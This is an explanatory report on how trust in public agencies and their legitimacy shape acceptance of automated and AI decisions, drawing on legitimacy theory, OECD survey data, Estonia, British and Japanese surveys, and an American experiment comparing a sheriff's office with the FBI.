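# How the legitimacy of public agencies shapes acceptance of their AI decisions

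## What legitimacy means and three ways distrust could affect AI decisions

Public agencies in many countries use automated decisions, defined broadly here as decisions that a computer system makes or substantially shapes. A red-light camera records a car crossing the line, and the owner gets a fine. A benefits office uses a program to apply income rules to an application and calculate the payment. A police department feeds old crime reports into a statistical model and sends patrols where the model predicts crime. The deploying agency is the public body that uses the system and answers for its decisions.

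Parviainen, Koski and colleagues (2025) point out in *Building and Eroding the Citizen–State Relationship in the Era of Algorithmic Decision-Making* that most of the systems in public services follow fixed rules written by people and do not learn from data. These systems are not AI in the sense the word has had since chatbots appeared.

People who receive an AI decision from a public agency usually know very little about the software. They often do have an opinion of the agency, so they may judge the decision by that opinion. If so, existing distrust of an agency might carry over unchanged when it starts using AI, or it might get worse. Alternatively, people who think badly of officials might prefer to deal with a machine.

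### Legitimacy, trust and acceptance

Perceived legitimacy is the belief that an authority has the right to decide and that people should respect its decisions. The psychologist Tom Tyler argues in *Psychological perspectives on legitimacy and legitimation* (2006) that people who hold this belief obey rules voluntarily, because they feel they ought to and not only because they fear a penalty.

Belief in an authority's legitimacy comes largely from how the authority treats people, according to *The Impact of Psychological Science on Policing in the United States* (Tyler, Goff and MacCoun, 2015). The paper lists four things people look for, which together make up procedural fairness: a chance to tell their side before the decision (voice), consistent rules applied to the facts (neutrality), courtesy and regard for their rights (respect), and signs that the authority means well (trustworthy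 motives). An automated decision could plausibly do well on neutrality and badly on voice. For example, a traffic camera applies the same threshold to every car, but drivers can't explain to it that an ambulance was coming up behind them.

Good results do not seem to be enough. Violent crime in the United States fell by 48% after 1993, Tyler and colleagues note, yet in Gallup's polls 52% of Americans expressed confidence in the police in 1993 and 53% in 2014. In the 2014 poll the figure was 58% among white Americans and 31% among Black Americans. (Some of those people may never have noticed that crime fell, so this is not a clean test.)

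Political scientists divide the concept differently. Vivien Schmidt, in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (2013), distinguishes input legitimacy, which rests on citizens' participation and government's response to it, from output legitimacy, which rests on policies that work. She adds a third kind between them, throughput legitimacy, which depends on whether the process is competent, accountable, transparent and open. For an automated benefits system, input legitimacy would depend on whether elected representatives and claimants had a say in adopting it, throughput legitimacy on whether people can find out how it works and hold somebody responsible, and output legitimacy on whether the right people get the right amount.

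Schmidt and Wood (2019) argue in *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy* that good results can make up for thin participation, and strong participation for poor results, but a good process cannot make up for a lack of either. A corrupt or biased process, however, discredits both. This theory is about the European Union and was not designed for algorithms. If it carries over, transparency rules and audits, which mostly repair the process, might prevent a loss of legitimacy without creating much of it.

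Schmidt's criteria are standards for judging a government, whereas Tyler's legitimacy is a fact about what people believe, and the two can differ sharply. Levi, Sacks and Tyler (2009) write in *Conceptualizing Legitimacy, Measuring Legitimating Beliefs* that legitimacy in the psychological sense means only that the population goes along with the exercise of power, and that governments have often won support for morally dubious laws. High acceptance of an automated decision is therefore not evidence that the decision deserves to be accepted.

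Institutional trust is a person's expectation that a public body will act competently and fairly. The most influential definition of legitimacy in criminology includes trust, alongside a felt duty to obey. *Carving Up Concepts*, a chapter on attitudes to legal authority, argues for distinguishing trust from legitimacy more carefully. Jackson and Oliveira (2021), in *Legitimacy, trust and legal cynicism*, treat legitimacy as the belief that an authority has the right to rule, and trustworthiness as one of the criteria people use to form that belief. Their distinction is useful in practice because, if legitimacy is defined to include trust, the finding that trusting people see decisions as more legitimate is partly true by definition.

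Acceptance means willingness to support, use or comply with an automated decision, depending on what a study measured. In Levi and colleagues' model, trustworthy government and fair procedures lead people to feel obliged to obey, and this sense of obligation leads them to comply. Using interviews with 23,151 people in 18 African countries in 2005, they found that people who saw government as trustworthy and fair were more willing to defer to the police, the courts and the tax department.

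But any of these links can fail. A driver may pay a fine she thinks is outrageous because contesting it would cost her a day's wages. A claimant may trust the benefits office and still want a person to read his file. Distrust is also sometimes correct. Parviainen and colleagues cite the political theorist Russell Hardin's view that doubt is the proper attitude to a government that performs poorly.

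Researchers do not always separate these concepts. In *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI and complained that perception, attitude, acceptance and trust are often used as synonyms. Questionnaires can also mix them. In *With AI through the energy crisis*, a German experiment on where to build wind turbines, Lünich, Roth and Starke (2026) used agreement with the statement "I accept the decision" as one of their measures of output legitimacy. This is defensible, but it means the same answer can be scored as legitimacy in one study and acceptance in another.

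### Transfer, amplification and substitution

Distrust of an agency could affect acceptance of its automated decisions in three ways. Under transfer, distrust lowers acceptance of the agency's human and automated decisions equally, because people attribute both to the agency and care little whether software was involved. Under amplification, distrust lowers acceptance of automated decisions more than of human ones, perhaps because the system gives a suspect agency another way to avoid accountability. Under substitution, distrust of officials makes automated decisions more attractive relative to human ones, because a machine cannot take a bribe.

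One equation covers all of them:

acceptance = b0 + b1(AI) + b2(trust) + b3(AI × trust)

Here AI is 1 if a system makes the decision and 0 if an official does, and trust is 1 for people who trust the agency and 0 for people who do not. So b0 is the rating that distrusting people give a human decision, b1 is the change in their rating when AI decides instead, and b2 is how much higher trusting people rate a human decision than distrusting people do. The term of interest, b3, is the effect of AI among trusting people minus its effect among distrusting people.

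In a hypothetical example, people rate decisions from 0 to 100. Trusting people give a human decision 70 and an AI decision 60, a difference of 10 points. Distrusting people give the human decision 50. So b0 is 50 and b2 is 20, and the other coefficients depend on how distrusting people rate the AI decision.

| | Distrusting people's rating of AI | b1 | b3 | Trust gap for the AI decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
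| Transfer | 40 | −10 | −10 − (−10) = 0 | 60 − 40 = 20 |
| Amplification | 25 | −25 | −10 − (−25) = +15 | 60 − 25 = 35 |
| Substitution | 55 | +5 | −10 − 5 = −15 | 60 − 55 = 5 |

A b3 of zero means transfer, a positive b3 means amplification, and a negative b3 means substitution. In the table, distrusting people prefer the AI decision, but substitution can also occur when they prefer the human one. If they had rated the AI decision 45, they would have rated it 5 points below the human decision, while trusting people rate it 10 points below, and b3 would be −5.

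In the last column, trusting people rate the AI decision higher in every row, even under substitution. A pollster who asks only about AI will therefore find a positive correlation between trust and acceptance whichever hypothesis is true, because the poll measures only the sum of b2 and b3.

An experiment that compares human and AI decisions without measuring trust can't separate the hypotheses either, because it gives only the average AI penalty. With equal numbers of trusting and distrusting people, that average is 17.5 points in the amplification row, the same as if everyone rated AI decisions 17.5 points lower. To separate the hypotheses, a study needs ratings of both human and AI decisions from both trusting and distrusting people.

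Even then, b3 depends on the scale. "Equally" means by the same number of points, and 10 points is a seventh of 70 but a fifth of 50. The scale also has a floor. If distrusting people already give the human decision 8 out of 100, using AI can lower their rating by at most 8 points, and b3 comes out negative even if they loathe the system. This would look like substitution but would be caused by the floor.

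### Experiments, and what they can establish

The usual tool is the survey experiment, in which researchers randomly assign respondents to read different descriptions so that they can attribute any differences in their answers to the descriptions. Of the studies that Biały and colleagues reviewed, however, nearly 60% relied on surveys and only 12.4% on survey experiments.

Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2022), in *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines*, ran a typical experiment online, with short scenarios about police patrols, school admissions and the placing of refugees. Some participants read that a human decided alone, others that an algorithm decided and no human could overrule it. In two further versions, an official received the algorithm's prediction and either always did her own analysis as well or usually relied on the algorithm. People rated the procedure fairest when the official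 had the prediction and always did her own analysis, and least fair when the algorithm decided alone. So b1 depends on which human procedure a researcher compares with which automated one.

The wind-turbine experiment illustrates how much that choice matters. Lünich and colleagues surveyed 1,205 Germans between 22 July and 3 August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out. In one version a citizens' council preselected the sites, in the other an AI system proposed them, and in both the regional authority had the final say. The AI version scored 0.23 points lower on a five-point scale of input legitimacy, with no detectable difference in throughput or output legitimacy. But planning procedures do not routinely include a citizens' council, and the researchers warn that the lower score may reflect the council's absence more than opposition to the AI.

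They also found that people's trust in AI mattered more when AI was involved, at least for how fair the process seemed and how much people favoured the decision. This resembles a b3, but it concerns trust in the technology rather than the agency, so it is not evidence of amplification. *Using automated decision-making (ADM) to allocate Covid-19 vaccinations* (2021) raises a similar difficulty. Its hypothesis rightly crosses the type of decision (human or automated) with trust, but it pairs automated decisions with trust in automation and human decisions with trust in humans.

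Because studies use different scales, researchers often report standardized effects, which express a difference in standard deviations, a measure of how widely answers spread. If the standard deviation in the invented example were 25 points, a 10-point penalty would be an effect of 0.4. Conventions for standardizing vary. Lünich and colleagues report an effect of 0.12 for their input result, but they also standardized the human-or-AI variable. The full difference between the human and AI versions is about a quarter of a standard deviation, which is still a small effect.

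A conjoint design is a survey experiment that varies many features at once. For example, respondents might choose between two benefit systems whose error rate, human review and deploying agency are set at random. From thousands of responses, researchers can estimate how much each feature influences the choice.

Being able to vary the agency at random is an advantage because researchers can't assign trust at random. Distrusting people are also more often financially insecure, less educated or members of groups that face discrimination, and any of these differences might explain why they react differently to AI. Bansak (2017), in *A Generalized Framework for the Estimation of Causal Moderation Effects*, distinguishes the claim that a treatment's effect differs between groups from the claim that the characteristic defining the groups causes the difference. An ordinary b3 supports only the first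 claim.

His remedy is to compare trusting and distrusting people of similar background among those who saw the human decision, do the same among those who saw the AI decision, and subtract one result from the other. This works if the researcher has measured every background difference that matters, which is difficult. An agency that only wants to predict who will object to its new system can use the unadjusted difference. The adjustment matters if the agency hopes to make the system welcome by first repairing its own reputation, because that plan relies on the causal claim.

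### When the system changes the trust

People's trust affects how they respond to a decision, but the decision can also change their trust. Parviainen and colleagues argue that automated systems can build or erode trust between citizens and the state, and that a scandal over an algorithm can turn people against the administration as a whole, citing the Dutch childcare benefits affair among their examples. They also cite a count of more than 60 automated decision projects that governments in Australia, Canada, Europe, New Zealand and the United States cancelled or paused. Trust does not always fall, however. They note that people who find a procedure incomprehensible sometimes compensate with excessive and groundless trust in the authorities.

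Experiments can test the reverse effect by treating trust as the outcome. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) does this in a British study that also asks whether people feel they are losing control. However, the reverse effect complicates estimating b3. If reading about an AI decision lowers respondents' trust in the agency, and the trust question comes afterwards, the experiment itself moves people from the trusting group to the distrusting one. Bansak's method assumes that this does not happen, and asking about trust first is a simple safeguard.

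Outside an experiment, it may be unclear whether people distrusted an agency before they encountered its AI. If a faulty system stopped a woman's benefits some years ago, and she now says in a survey that she distrusts the agency and dislikes its AI, researchers can't tell from those two answers that the system came before the distrust.

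## Digital government surveys: trusting people and trusting countries

Governments put services online long before they added AI, and researchers studying that change usually separated trust in the technology from trust in the institution running it. Internet voting shows why both matter. At a polling station anyone can watch the ballot box, but someone voting from home has to believe that the software records her choice correctly and that the officials running it are honest. Estonia has used nationwide internet voting for two decades. Romanov (2026), in *Creating trust and distrust in internet voting*, interviewed experts there and asked citizens to rank statements about the system, to see which opinions go together. One set of opinions expressed trust based on habit, convenience and reliable institutions. Another mainly expressed a wish for more openness and easier access. Sceptics worried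 about opaque software, human error and control held by a few people.

Trust and use probably reinforce each other. Espinosa and Pino (2024), in *E-Government as a Development Strategy*, attribute Estonia's development partly to rules that emphasize transparency, trust and security. These rules presumably made people more willing to start using online services. Romanov finds that years of using services that work have given Estonians well-developed reasons for trusting them. It is less clear how much of this carries over to AI, because an online tax form applies the same rules as the paper one, whereas an AI system may make judgements that officials used to make.

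### What people expect of government AI

The broadest recent evidence comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies. Its 2025 trust survey covered 33 member countries and five candidates for membership. In most of these countries, fieldwork ran from September to November 2025, according to the OECD's *Drivers of trust over time* (2026), so respondents had had nearly three years to get used to chatbots. New Zealand's sample alone had 2,004 people, according to Transparency International New Zealand's *Drivers of Trust in Public Institutions*.

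Interviewers and online forms put a new question to respondents in 2025: if government agencies use AI in the future, how confident are you that they will achieve six outcomes? People answered from 0 to 10, and the OECD counted 6 or more as confident. The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) gives these averages for member countries:

| Outcome | Share confident |
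|---|---|
| Services better tailored to individual needs | 43% |
| Lower costs | 42% |
| Human oversight and final say in critical areas | 37% |
| Fair and unbiased treatment | 35% |
| Transparency about how and where agencies use AI | 34% |
| Protection of personal information | 32% |

The top two outcomes concern an agency's results, and the other four concern how it behaves while producing them. In Schmidt's terms, people expect AI to improve output legitimacy more than throughput legitimacy. The difference is only 5 to 11 points, but it appears in most countries and across demographic groups.

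On average, 35% of people were not confident about any of the six outcomes. Another 25% were confident about one or two, 19% about three or four, and 22% about five or six. The OECD calls the 35% "very sceptical", which is too strong for some of them, because an answer of 5 or "don't know" also counts as not confident. Someone who answered "don't know" to all six questions would therefore be classed as very sceptical. Up to a quarter of the answers on each outcome were either 5 or "don't know".

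The question also measures what people expect AI to do rather than whether they support it, so it is only an indirect measure of acceptance. Someone may expect AI to cut costs and oppose it because the savings would come from closing their local benefits office. An earlier OECD survey, from 2024, came closer to measuring acceptance. It found that 40% of people thought using AI to help process and approve applications for social programmes would be good for users, 25% thought it would not, and 30% were unsure.

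### Why trusting countries can be sceptical

People who trust their government tend to be more optimistic about its use of AI, the OECD found, but countries where many people trust the government are not reliably more optimistic. More than 40% of people in Norway had low confidence in government AI, and so did more than 40% in Estonia, though 57% of Norwegians trusted their national government and only 37% of Estonians did. ("Low confidence" here must mean confidence in none of the six outcomes. If it included people who were confident about one or two, the average would be 60%, and 40% would be unusually optimistic.)

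This may sound contradictory, but it isn't. Consider two invented countries:

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Share who trust the government | 70% | 40% |
| Optimistic about AI, among those who trust it | 45% | 65% |
| Optimistic about AI, among the rest | 20% | 35% |
| Optimistic about AI, whole country | 37.5% | 47% |

Overall optimism is 0.7 × 45 + 0.3 × 20 = 37.5 in country A and 0.4 × 65 + 0.6 × 35 = 47 in country B. Trusting people are more optimistic than others in both countries, by 25 points in A and 30 in B, but A is less optimistic overall even though a larger share of its people are trusting.

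This is because people in B are more optimistic about AI at either level of trust. If A had only B's share of trusting people, its optimism would fall to 30%, so its extra trust adds 7.5 points. But lower optimism within each group takes away 17 points. Something other than trust has to account for those 17 points, such as press coverage, past scandals, or how people in a country use a 0-to-10 scale.

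Even if trusting people like government AI, a trusting country may not welcome it, as the Norwegian case suggests. A minister who reads the first finding might wrongly conclude that the country will. This mistake is the reverse of the ecological fallacy, and just as easy to make here. The ecological fallacy is inferring what individuals are like from averages for their countries.

The table below shows trust in the national government in 2025 and views of government AI for the member countries the OECD singles out as sceptical or positive. Average trust across the OECD was 40%.

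| Country | Trust the national government | View of government AI |
|---|---|---|
| Iceland | 59% | Over 40% very sceptical |
| Norway | 57% | Over 40% very sceptical |
| Ireland | 44% | Over 40% very sceptical |
| Estonia | 37% | Over 40% very sceptical |
| United Kingdom | 33% | Over 40% very sceptical |
| Latvia | 27% | Over 40% very sceptical |
| Slovak Republic | 23% | Over 40% very sceptical |
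| Switzerland | 62% | Notably positive |
| Korea | 51% | Notably positive |

The polling company Ipsos ran the survey in most countries, but Iceland, Ireland and Norway used other organisations, and in Norway some people filled in paper forms. Those are the three most trusting countries on the sceptical list. Among the countries Ipsos surveyed, the four sceptical ones all have below-average trust and the two positive ones have above-average trust. If Ipsos's online samples contain more people who are comfortable with technology, some of the apparent scepticism in Norway and Iceland could come from the method. But these nine countries are only the extremes. France (22%) and Greece (24%) have very little trust in government and are not on the sceptical list, so the OECD's conclusion probably still holds.

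National trust can also change quickly. In Norway it fell by 16 points between 2021 and 2023 (OECD, 2024) and then rose by 9. In Iceland it rose from 36% to 59% between 2023 and 2025. The AI question was first asked in 2025, so nobody can yet say whether opinions of government AI rise and fall with trust.

### What goes with optimism inside a country

The OECD also ran a regression to predict how many of the six outcomes a person is confident about. The average is about 2.2, the sum of the six shares in the first table. The regression includes country fixed effects, so it compares people only with others in the same country and does not explain differences between countries.

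By this measure, the opinion of government most strongly correlated with optimism is confidence that it will regulate new technologies appropriately. People who think this likely are confident about 0.75 more outcomes than otherwise similar people who don't. The figure is 0.40 for confidence that the government balances the interests of present and future generations, 0.39 for confidence that the country will cut greenhouse gas emissions, and 0.38 for confidence that the government can work with business and unions on long-term problems. It is 0.25 for believing that agencies use personal data only for legitimate purposes. Trust in the national government and in the civil service is also correlated with optimism, but less strongly than the leading measures are.

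The result for regulation is less informative than it looks. The survey question reads, in part, "If new technologies (for example artificial intelligence) became available", and then asks whether the government would regulate them appropriately. Both this question and the outcome it predicts therefore measure whether people expect the government to handle AI well. The modest result for trust may understate how much trust matters. The regression holds constant people's opinions on evidence, fairness, data use and much else, and these are a large part of why anyone trusts a government. The result therefore reflects only the part of trust that those opinions don't account for.

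The OECD sees a possible virtuous cycle in which good governance makes people more optimistic about AI, and good uses of AI then raise trust. That may be right, but respondents answered the survey only once, so the data cannot show whether trust or optimism came first.

Some scepticism seems to be specifically about AI. Older people trust the national government slightly more than younger people do, yet 41% of those aged 50 and over were very sceptical about government AI, against 24% of those under 30. Familiarity with AI matters a lot too. People who say they could explain AI to someone else were confident about 0.74 more outcomes than people who don't know what it is, almost exactly the figure for regulation. Less educated and financially insecure people are warier of both the government and its AI, so their scepticism looks more like ordinary distrust of government.

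### Simple and complex tasks in Britain and Japan

The OECD asked about AI in government as a whole, whereas Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2026), in *Support for AI in Public Administration*, asked separately about "simple routine tasks" and "complex tasks". They surveyed online panels in the United Kingdom and Japan in November 2024. Respondents rated their support for AI performing each type of task in public administration from 1 (do not support at all) to 5 (support completely), and their trust in government from 1 to 7. The researchers included the 987 British and 2,157 Japanese respondents who had answered every question used in the analysis.

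The coefficients below show how much support rises with each additional point of trust, among people similar in age, sex, education, political ideology, willingness to take risks and trust in other people. The last column also holds constant whether people find AI frightening, think it beneficial and feel they know how it can help them.

| | Average support | Trust coefficient | With attitudes to AI held constant |
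|---|---|---|---|
| UK, simple tasks | 2.72 | 0.134 | 0.063 |
| UK, complex tasks | 2.23 | 0.096 | 0.040 |
| Japan, simple tasks | 3.08 | 0.076 | 0.047 |
| Japan, complex tasks | 2.75 | 0.086 | 0.061 |

Pickering and colleagues describe the British and Japanese publics as relatively open to AI for routine work. That seems to overstate British openness, since the British average is below the midpoint of 3. Only the Japanese rating for simple tasks is above the midpoint.

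A British respondent with the most trust in government would score about 0.8 points (6 × 0.134) higher on simple tasks than one with the least, and about 0.6 points higher on complex tasks. In Japan, the difference is about 0.5 points for both kinds of task. These effects are noticeable on a five-point scale, though few people are at either extreme of trust.

Controlling for attitudes to AI reduces the coefficients on trust by between roughly 30% and 60%, and the one for complex tasks in Britain is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The data fit two explanations. People who trust the government may think AI is beneficial because they expect the government to use and regulate it sensibly. Attitudes to AI would then be one of the ways trust affects acceptance, and the last column would leave out part of that effect. Or some people may simply be more optimistic about everything,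 including governments and computers, in which case the earlier column overstates the effect of trust. Either way, the belief that AI is beneficial is a much stronger predictor than trust, at 0.355 per point for simple tasks in Britain and 0.328 in Japan.

Japan is both more trusting and more supportive than Britain in this study, which matches the pattern among individuals. But trust can't explain much of the gap in support. Average trust was 3.35 in Japan and 2.84 in Britain, a difference of about half a point. Multiplied by either country's coefficient for trust, that difference accounts for between a tenth and a fifth of Japan's lead on simple tasks, and less than a tenth on complex ones.

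### Explaining Estonia

Estonia is a puzzle because its government is so digital. Social Europe's *Estonia's Digital Frontier* (2025) cites government claims that every state service, including divorce, was available online by December 2024. If good online services made people comfortable with government AI, Estonians should be among the most comfortable in the world.

Bad services are therefore an unlikely explanation. In a survey of 1,520 users of Estonian public e-services in October and November 2024, only 4% were dissatisfied, half the European average, and 72% of Estonian residents preferred to deal with public services online, ERR News reported. People who avoid online services would not have been in the sample. Drechsler (2018), in *Pathfinder*, complained that the standard rankings did not support Estonia's reputation as the world's leading digital government. Estonia now ranks well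 on the OECD's 2025 Digital Government Index, which scores governments' digital strategies and practices from 0 to 1. It scored 0.83 against an average of 0.70, although the OECD found gaps in how far Estonia involves users and measures their needs.

Four of the eight highest scorers that the OECD lists on that index (the United Kingdom, Norway, Estonia and Ireland) are also among the countries most sceptical about government AI. But living with a digital state doesn't necessarily make people wary of it. Korea scores higher than Estonia, at 0.95 according to the OECD, and its people are optimistic. Romanov also found that long experience consolidates trust in internet voting.

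An unpopular government is a more plausible explanation, but the OECD's survey gives it little support. In that survey, 37% of Estonians trusted the national government, only 3 points below the average and close to the 38% that the OECD (2024) found in 2023. The French and the Greeks trust their governments far less, yet they are not on the sceptical list. Daily Baltic's *Herem tops trust ratings among Estonia's ministers* (2026) reports lower figures for Estonian ministers, with average trust of 12% in May 2026 and 16% in September, but both polls came after the OECD's fieldwork.

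Estonians do have more specific doubts. Only 33% expected their government to regulate new technologies appropriately, compared with an average of 42%, and the share who believed that agencies use personal data only for legitimate purposes had fallen by at least 5 points. Confidence in regulation was also low in Ireland (30%), the Slovak Republic (28%) and Latvia (26%), and high in Switzerland (60%) and Korea (54%). Among these countries, then, confidence in regulation matches opinions of government AI more closely than trust does.

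However, the effect seems too small for this explanation. If Estonia closed its 9-point gap in confidence about regulation, and each newly confident person became confident about 0.75 more outcomes, the national average would rise by only about 0.07 outcomes out of six (0.09 × 0.75). Low confidence in regulation looks more like another result of whatever makes Estonians sceptical than the cause of their scepticism.

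A lack of formal oversight is not an obvious cause either, since Estonia has an AI Ethics Advisory Council and its Ministry of Justice and Digital Affairs coordinates national AI policy. The government also plans to give AI agents digital identities so that it can track their decisions (Aldane, 2026, *Estonia set to be first country to create digital identities for AI agents*), but it announced this after the survey. Estonians may not know about these arrangements or may have a low opinion of them.

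It remains possible that people who already get fast, convenient services see little for AI to improve. If so, Estonians should be more doubtful than other people that AI will improve services or lower costs, but no more doubtful about fairness or privacy. The commentary in Social Europe suggests instead that an efficient state without empathy reduces citizens to data points, which would predict doubts about human oversight and fair treatment. Estonians' answers on each of the six outcomes could help decide between these two explanations.

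### Why these surveys cannot show amplification

None of these surveys can show amplification, because their respondents never rated the same work done by officials without AI. Comparing simple with complex tasks does not solve this, since AI does the work in both.

The OECD's questions about data come closest to a comparison. Across member countries, 52% of people thought that agencies would use their personal data only for legitimate purposes, but only 32% were confident that agencies using AI would protect personal information from unauthorised access or misuse. Some of that 20-point difference may be a penalty for AI, but the questions also differ, because a person can think an agency is honest and still expect hackers to break into it. Even if the whole difference were due to AI, it would be an average across trusting and distrusting people, so it would not show whether the penalty differs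 between them.

A future survey could ask half its respondents the six questions unchanged, and ask the other half about the same outcomes when officials work without AI. It would also need to ask about trust in the agency that would use the system. The analyses here rely on trust in the national government and, in the OECD's case, the civil service as well, but trust can vary widely between public bodies. In Estonia in 2025, 37% of people trusted the national government and 70% trusted the police.

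## Police algorithms under a sheriff, the FBI and the German police

Police forces are useful for studying how an agency's legitimacy affects acceptance of its AI decisions, because people judge each force separately. An American may like the county sheriff but distrust the FBI, and both could buy the same software. Researchers can therefore keep the software constant and vary the agency.

### The same tool for a sheriff or the FBI

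For *Institutional factors driving citizen perceptions of AI in government*, Schiff, Schiff and colleagues ran such an experiment with 4,198 American adults between 24 November 2021 and 4 January 2022, almost a year before ChatGPT came out. The polling organisation Data for Progress recruited the respondents, and the researchers weighted the sample to resemble likely voters.

Each person read one short description of a law enforcement agency that was considering an AI tool. The researchers varied three features at random, which produced eight versions (a 2 × 2 × 2 design). The agency was either the respondent's local sheriff's office or the FBI. The tool either predicted where crime was likely, so that the agency could send officers there, or reviewed the agency's own cases for signs of officer misconduct. In half of the versions, the agency admitted that it did not yet have the resources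 and expertise to use the tool fully. Every version included a warning that, according to some researchers and non-profits, such systems might make errors and violate privacy without reducing crime.

This design helps because every respondent counts in every comparison. To compare the sheriff with the FBI, the researchers could include everyone who read about either one, whichever tool the description mentioned.

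Respondents then answered four questions on five-point scales. The table shows how much higher the answers were for the sheriff.

| Question | Sheriff's lead, in points | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the agency to use the tool responsibly | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Would pay more in taxes to help fund it | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Would share personal data to make it more accurate | 0.12 | 0.09 |
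| Support the agency's plan to use it | 0.07 | 0.06 |

Average support for the tool was 2.84 under the sheriff and 2.76 under the FBI, a difference small enough to be chance (p = 0.066). People leaned slightly against the tool in both cases.

Schiff and colleagues conclude that the public clearly prefers local to national police use of AI. This fairly summarizes the answers about trust but seems too strong for the answers about support. The trust question is largely about the agency, so people who already think well of their sheriff will give the sheriff a higher score almost regardless of the tool. Support for the plan is closer to acceptance, and the agency made little difference to it.

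About 42% of those who read about the FBI strongly opposed giving it tax money and their data, compared with 35% of those who read about a sheriff. People who trusted the agency were also much more willing to contribute (correlations of about 0.6). But taxpayers may simply prefer to spend money in their own county, whether or not it pays for AI.

The main analysis controls for how warmly respondents feel towards the police, but the researchers measured this after respondents had read the description. If reading about the FBI's plans made people feel less warmly towards the police in general, controlling for that feeling would remove part of the effect the analysis was meant to isolate. However, the results hardly change when the researchers leave out all the control variables.

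### An admission of incompetence that changed nothing

People were not warier of an agency that admitted it lacked the expertise to use its tool, although Schiff and colleagues had expected them to be. Among people who read about the FBI, the admission lowered trust by 0.02 points, with a margin of error of about 0.12 either way, so a large effect is unlikely. People also did not react to it more strongly when the agency was a sheriff's office, which would usually have fewer specialists.

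The researchers find this worrying, and it illustrates the difference between what people accept and what deserves acceptance. An agency that can't run a system properly is more likely to send officers to the wrong places or accuse the wrong colleague.

But the admission was mild. The agency added that it hoped to have the resources in future, which may have sounded like a candid request for a bigger budget. All participants had also just read that the tool might make errors and violate privacy, so a shortage of staff may not have seemed important. Describing an agency that had already mishandled a similar system would be a harder test.

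### Republicans, Democrats and the sheriff

The sheriff's average lead over the FBI varied widely by party. Republicans trusted the sheriff with the tool 0.64 points more than the FBI, and strong Republicans 0.58 points more, while strong Democrats trusted the sheriff 0.09 points less. For Republicans, the lead is more than half a standard deviation, which is large for an experiment that changed only the agency's name.

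Schiff and colleagues explain the sheriff's lead mainly by closeness: local officers know the community, so people trust them more. Closeness can't be the whole explanation, because a local sheriff is local for Democrats too. Most American sheriffs are Republicans, as the researchers point out, and the office itself may have conservative associations that a city police chief's does not. (They did not plan the comparison of parties in advance, so it deserves a little less confidence than the main result.)

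Party mattered less for what the tool did. Overall, people were about equally willing to see AI predict crime and check on officers. Republicans leaned towards predicting crime and Democrats towards checking on officers, as one might expect. The surprise is that strong Democrats supported both uses more than strong Republicans did:

| | Strong Democrats | Strong Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Support for AI that reviews officers' conduct | 3.08 | 2.58 |
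| Support for AI that predicts crime | 2.99 | 2.70 |

Yet Democrats rated the police about 16 points less warmly than Republicans did on a 100-point scale. If people simply extended their opinion of the police to police AI, Democrats should have been less supportive of it than Republicans.

Two explanations seem plausible. Democrats may like AI more in general, as some earlier research suggests, or they may expect an algorithm to be less biased than an officer, which would be substitution. There is some reason for caution about the second explanation, because Black respondents supported predictive policing slightly less, relative to the review of officers, than other respondents did. However, the difference was barely significant and did not appear in the other three questions.

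### Did opinions of the FBI follow the White House?

The experiment took place during Joe Biden's first year as president. Republicans may have distrusted the FBI's use of AI because they distrusted the FBI under a Democratic president. If so, opinions should have changed after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025.

In a Pew Research Center survey of 3,554 adults on 4–10 August 2025, Republicans were much more positive about the FBI than a year earlier, and Democrats much more negative (*Republicans' Views of Justice Department, FBI Rebound as Democrats' Views Shift*, 2025). The columnist J.D. Tuccille, an outspoken critic of the FBI, gives the percentages in *After Years of Abuses, Approval of the FBI and DOJ Depends on…* (2025), along with those from a 2023 poll by Penn State's McCourtney Institute. Gallup asked Americans on 2–16 September 2025 how good a job the FBI was doing,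 and reported the results in *Americans' Job Ratings of Six Key U.S. Agencies Worsen* (2025).

| Poll | President | Measure | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McCourtney Institute, 2023 | Biden | Trust the FBI always or most of the time | 32% | 70% |
| Pew Research Center, 2024 | Biden | Favourable view | 37% | 66% |
| Pew Research Center, August 2025 | Trump | Favourable view | 54% | 45% |
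| Gallup, September 2025 | Trump | Excellent or good job | 51% | 23% |

Only the two Pew rows are directly comparable. Democrats' much lower figure in September probably reflects Gallup's tougher question, since someone can view an agency favourably and still rate its recent work as only fair. The man who killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk was arrested during Gallup's fieldwork, which may have raised Republicans' rating of the FBI a little, but Pew had already found a similar level of approval among them in August.

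In Pew's surveys, Democrats went from a 29-point lead over Republicans in approval of the FBI to a 9-point deficit within a year. According to The Argument, an online magazine, Democrats' job ratings of the FBI in Gallup's polls were 50 points higher than Republicans' in 2022 but 28 points lower by September 2025.

This fits a pattern dating from the 1960s, in which trust in the federal government is higher in the president's party, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *Trust in government remains low, with significant partisan shifts* (2025). Views of the FBI follow this pattern less regularly. Republicans turned against it during Trump's first term, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Republicans have soured on the FBI, reflecting Trump's attacks, poll shows* (2018), even though Trump had chosen its director the year before. By September 2019, majorities of both parties viewed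 it favourably again, according to a Pew summary on the blog beSpacific. Trump was president throughout, so control of the White House can't explain either change. His attacks on the FBI are a better explanation for at least the first.

Polls from 2026 also suggest that holding the presidency does not guarantee approval. The Justice Department, which includes the FBI, fell to a new low in a Gallup poll, according to *U.S. Cabinet Department Job Ratings Worse This Year* (Jones, 2026). *Cabinet agencies see declining Republican support, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that only 27% of Americans viewed the department positively and that Republican support for cabinet departments had declined.

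The FBI's rating held up better. In *How Americans View Federal Agencies*, Atske (2026) reports that 48% of 5,062 adults surveyed between 28 September and 4 October 2026 viewed it favourably and 36% unfavourably. But a national average reveals little about who objects. Pew's overall ratings of the agencies with the biggest partisan swings changed only modestly between 2024 and 2025, because Republicans' gains offset Democrats' losses. An FBI official watching only the average would have missed that likely opposition to a new AI system had shifted from Republicans to Democrats.

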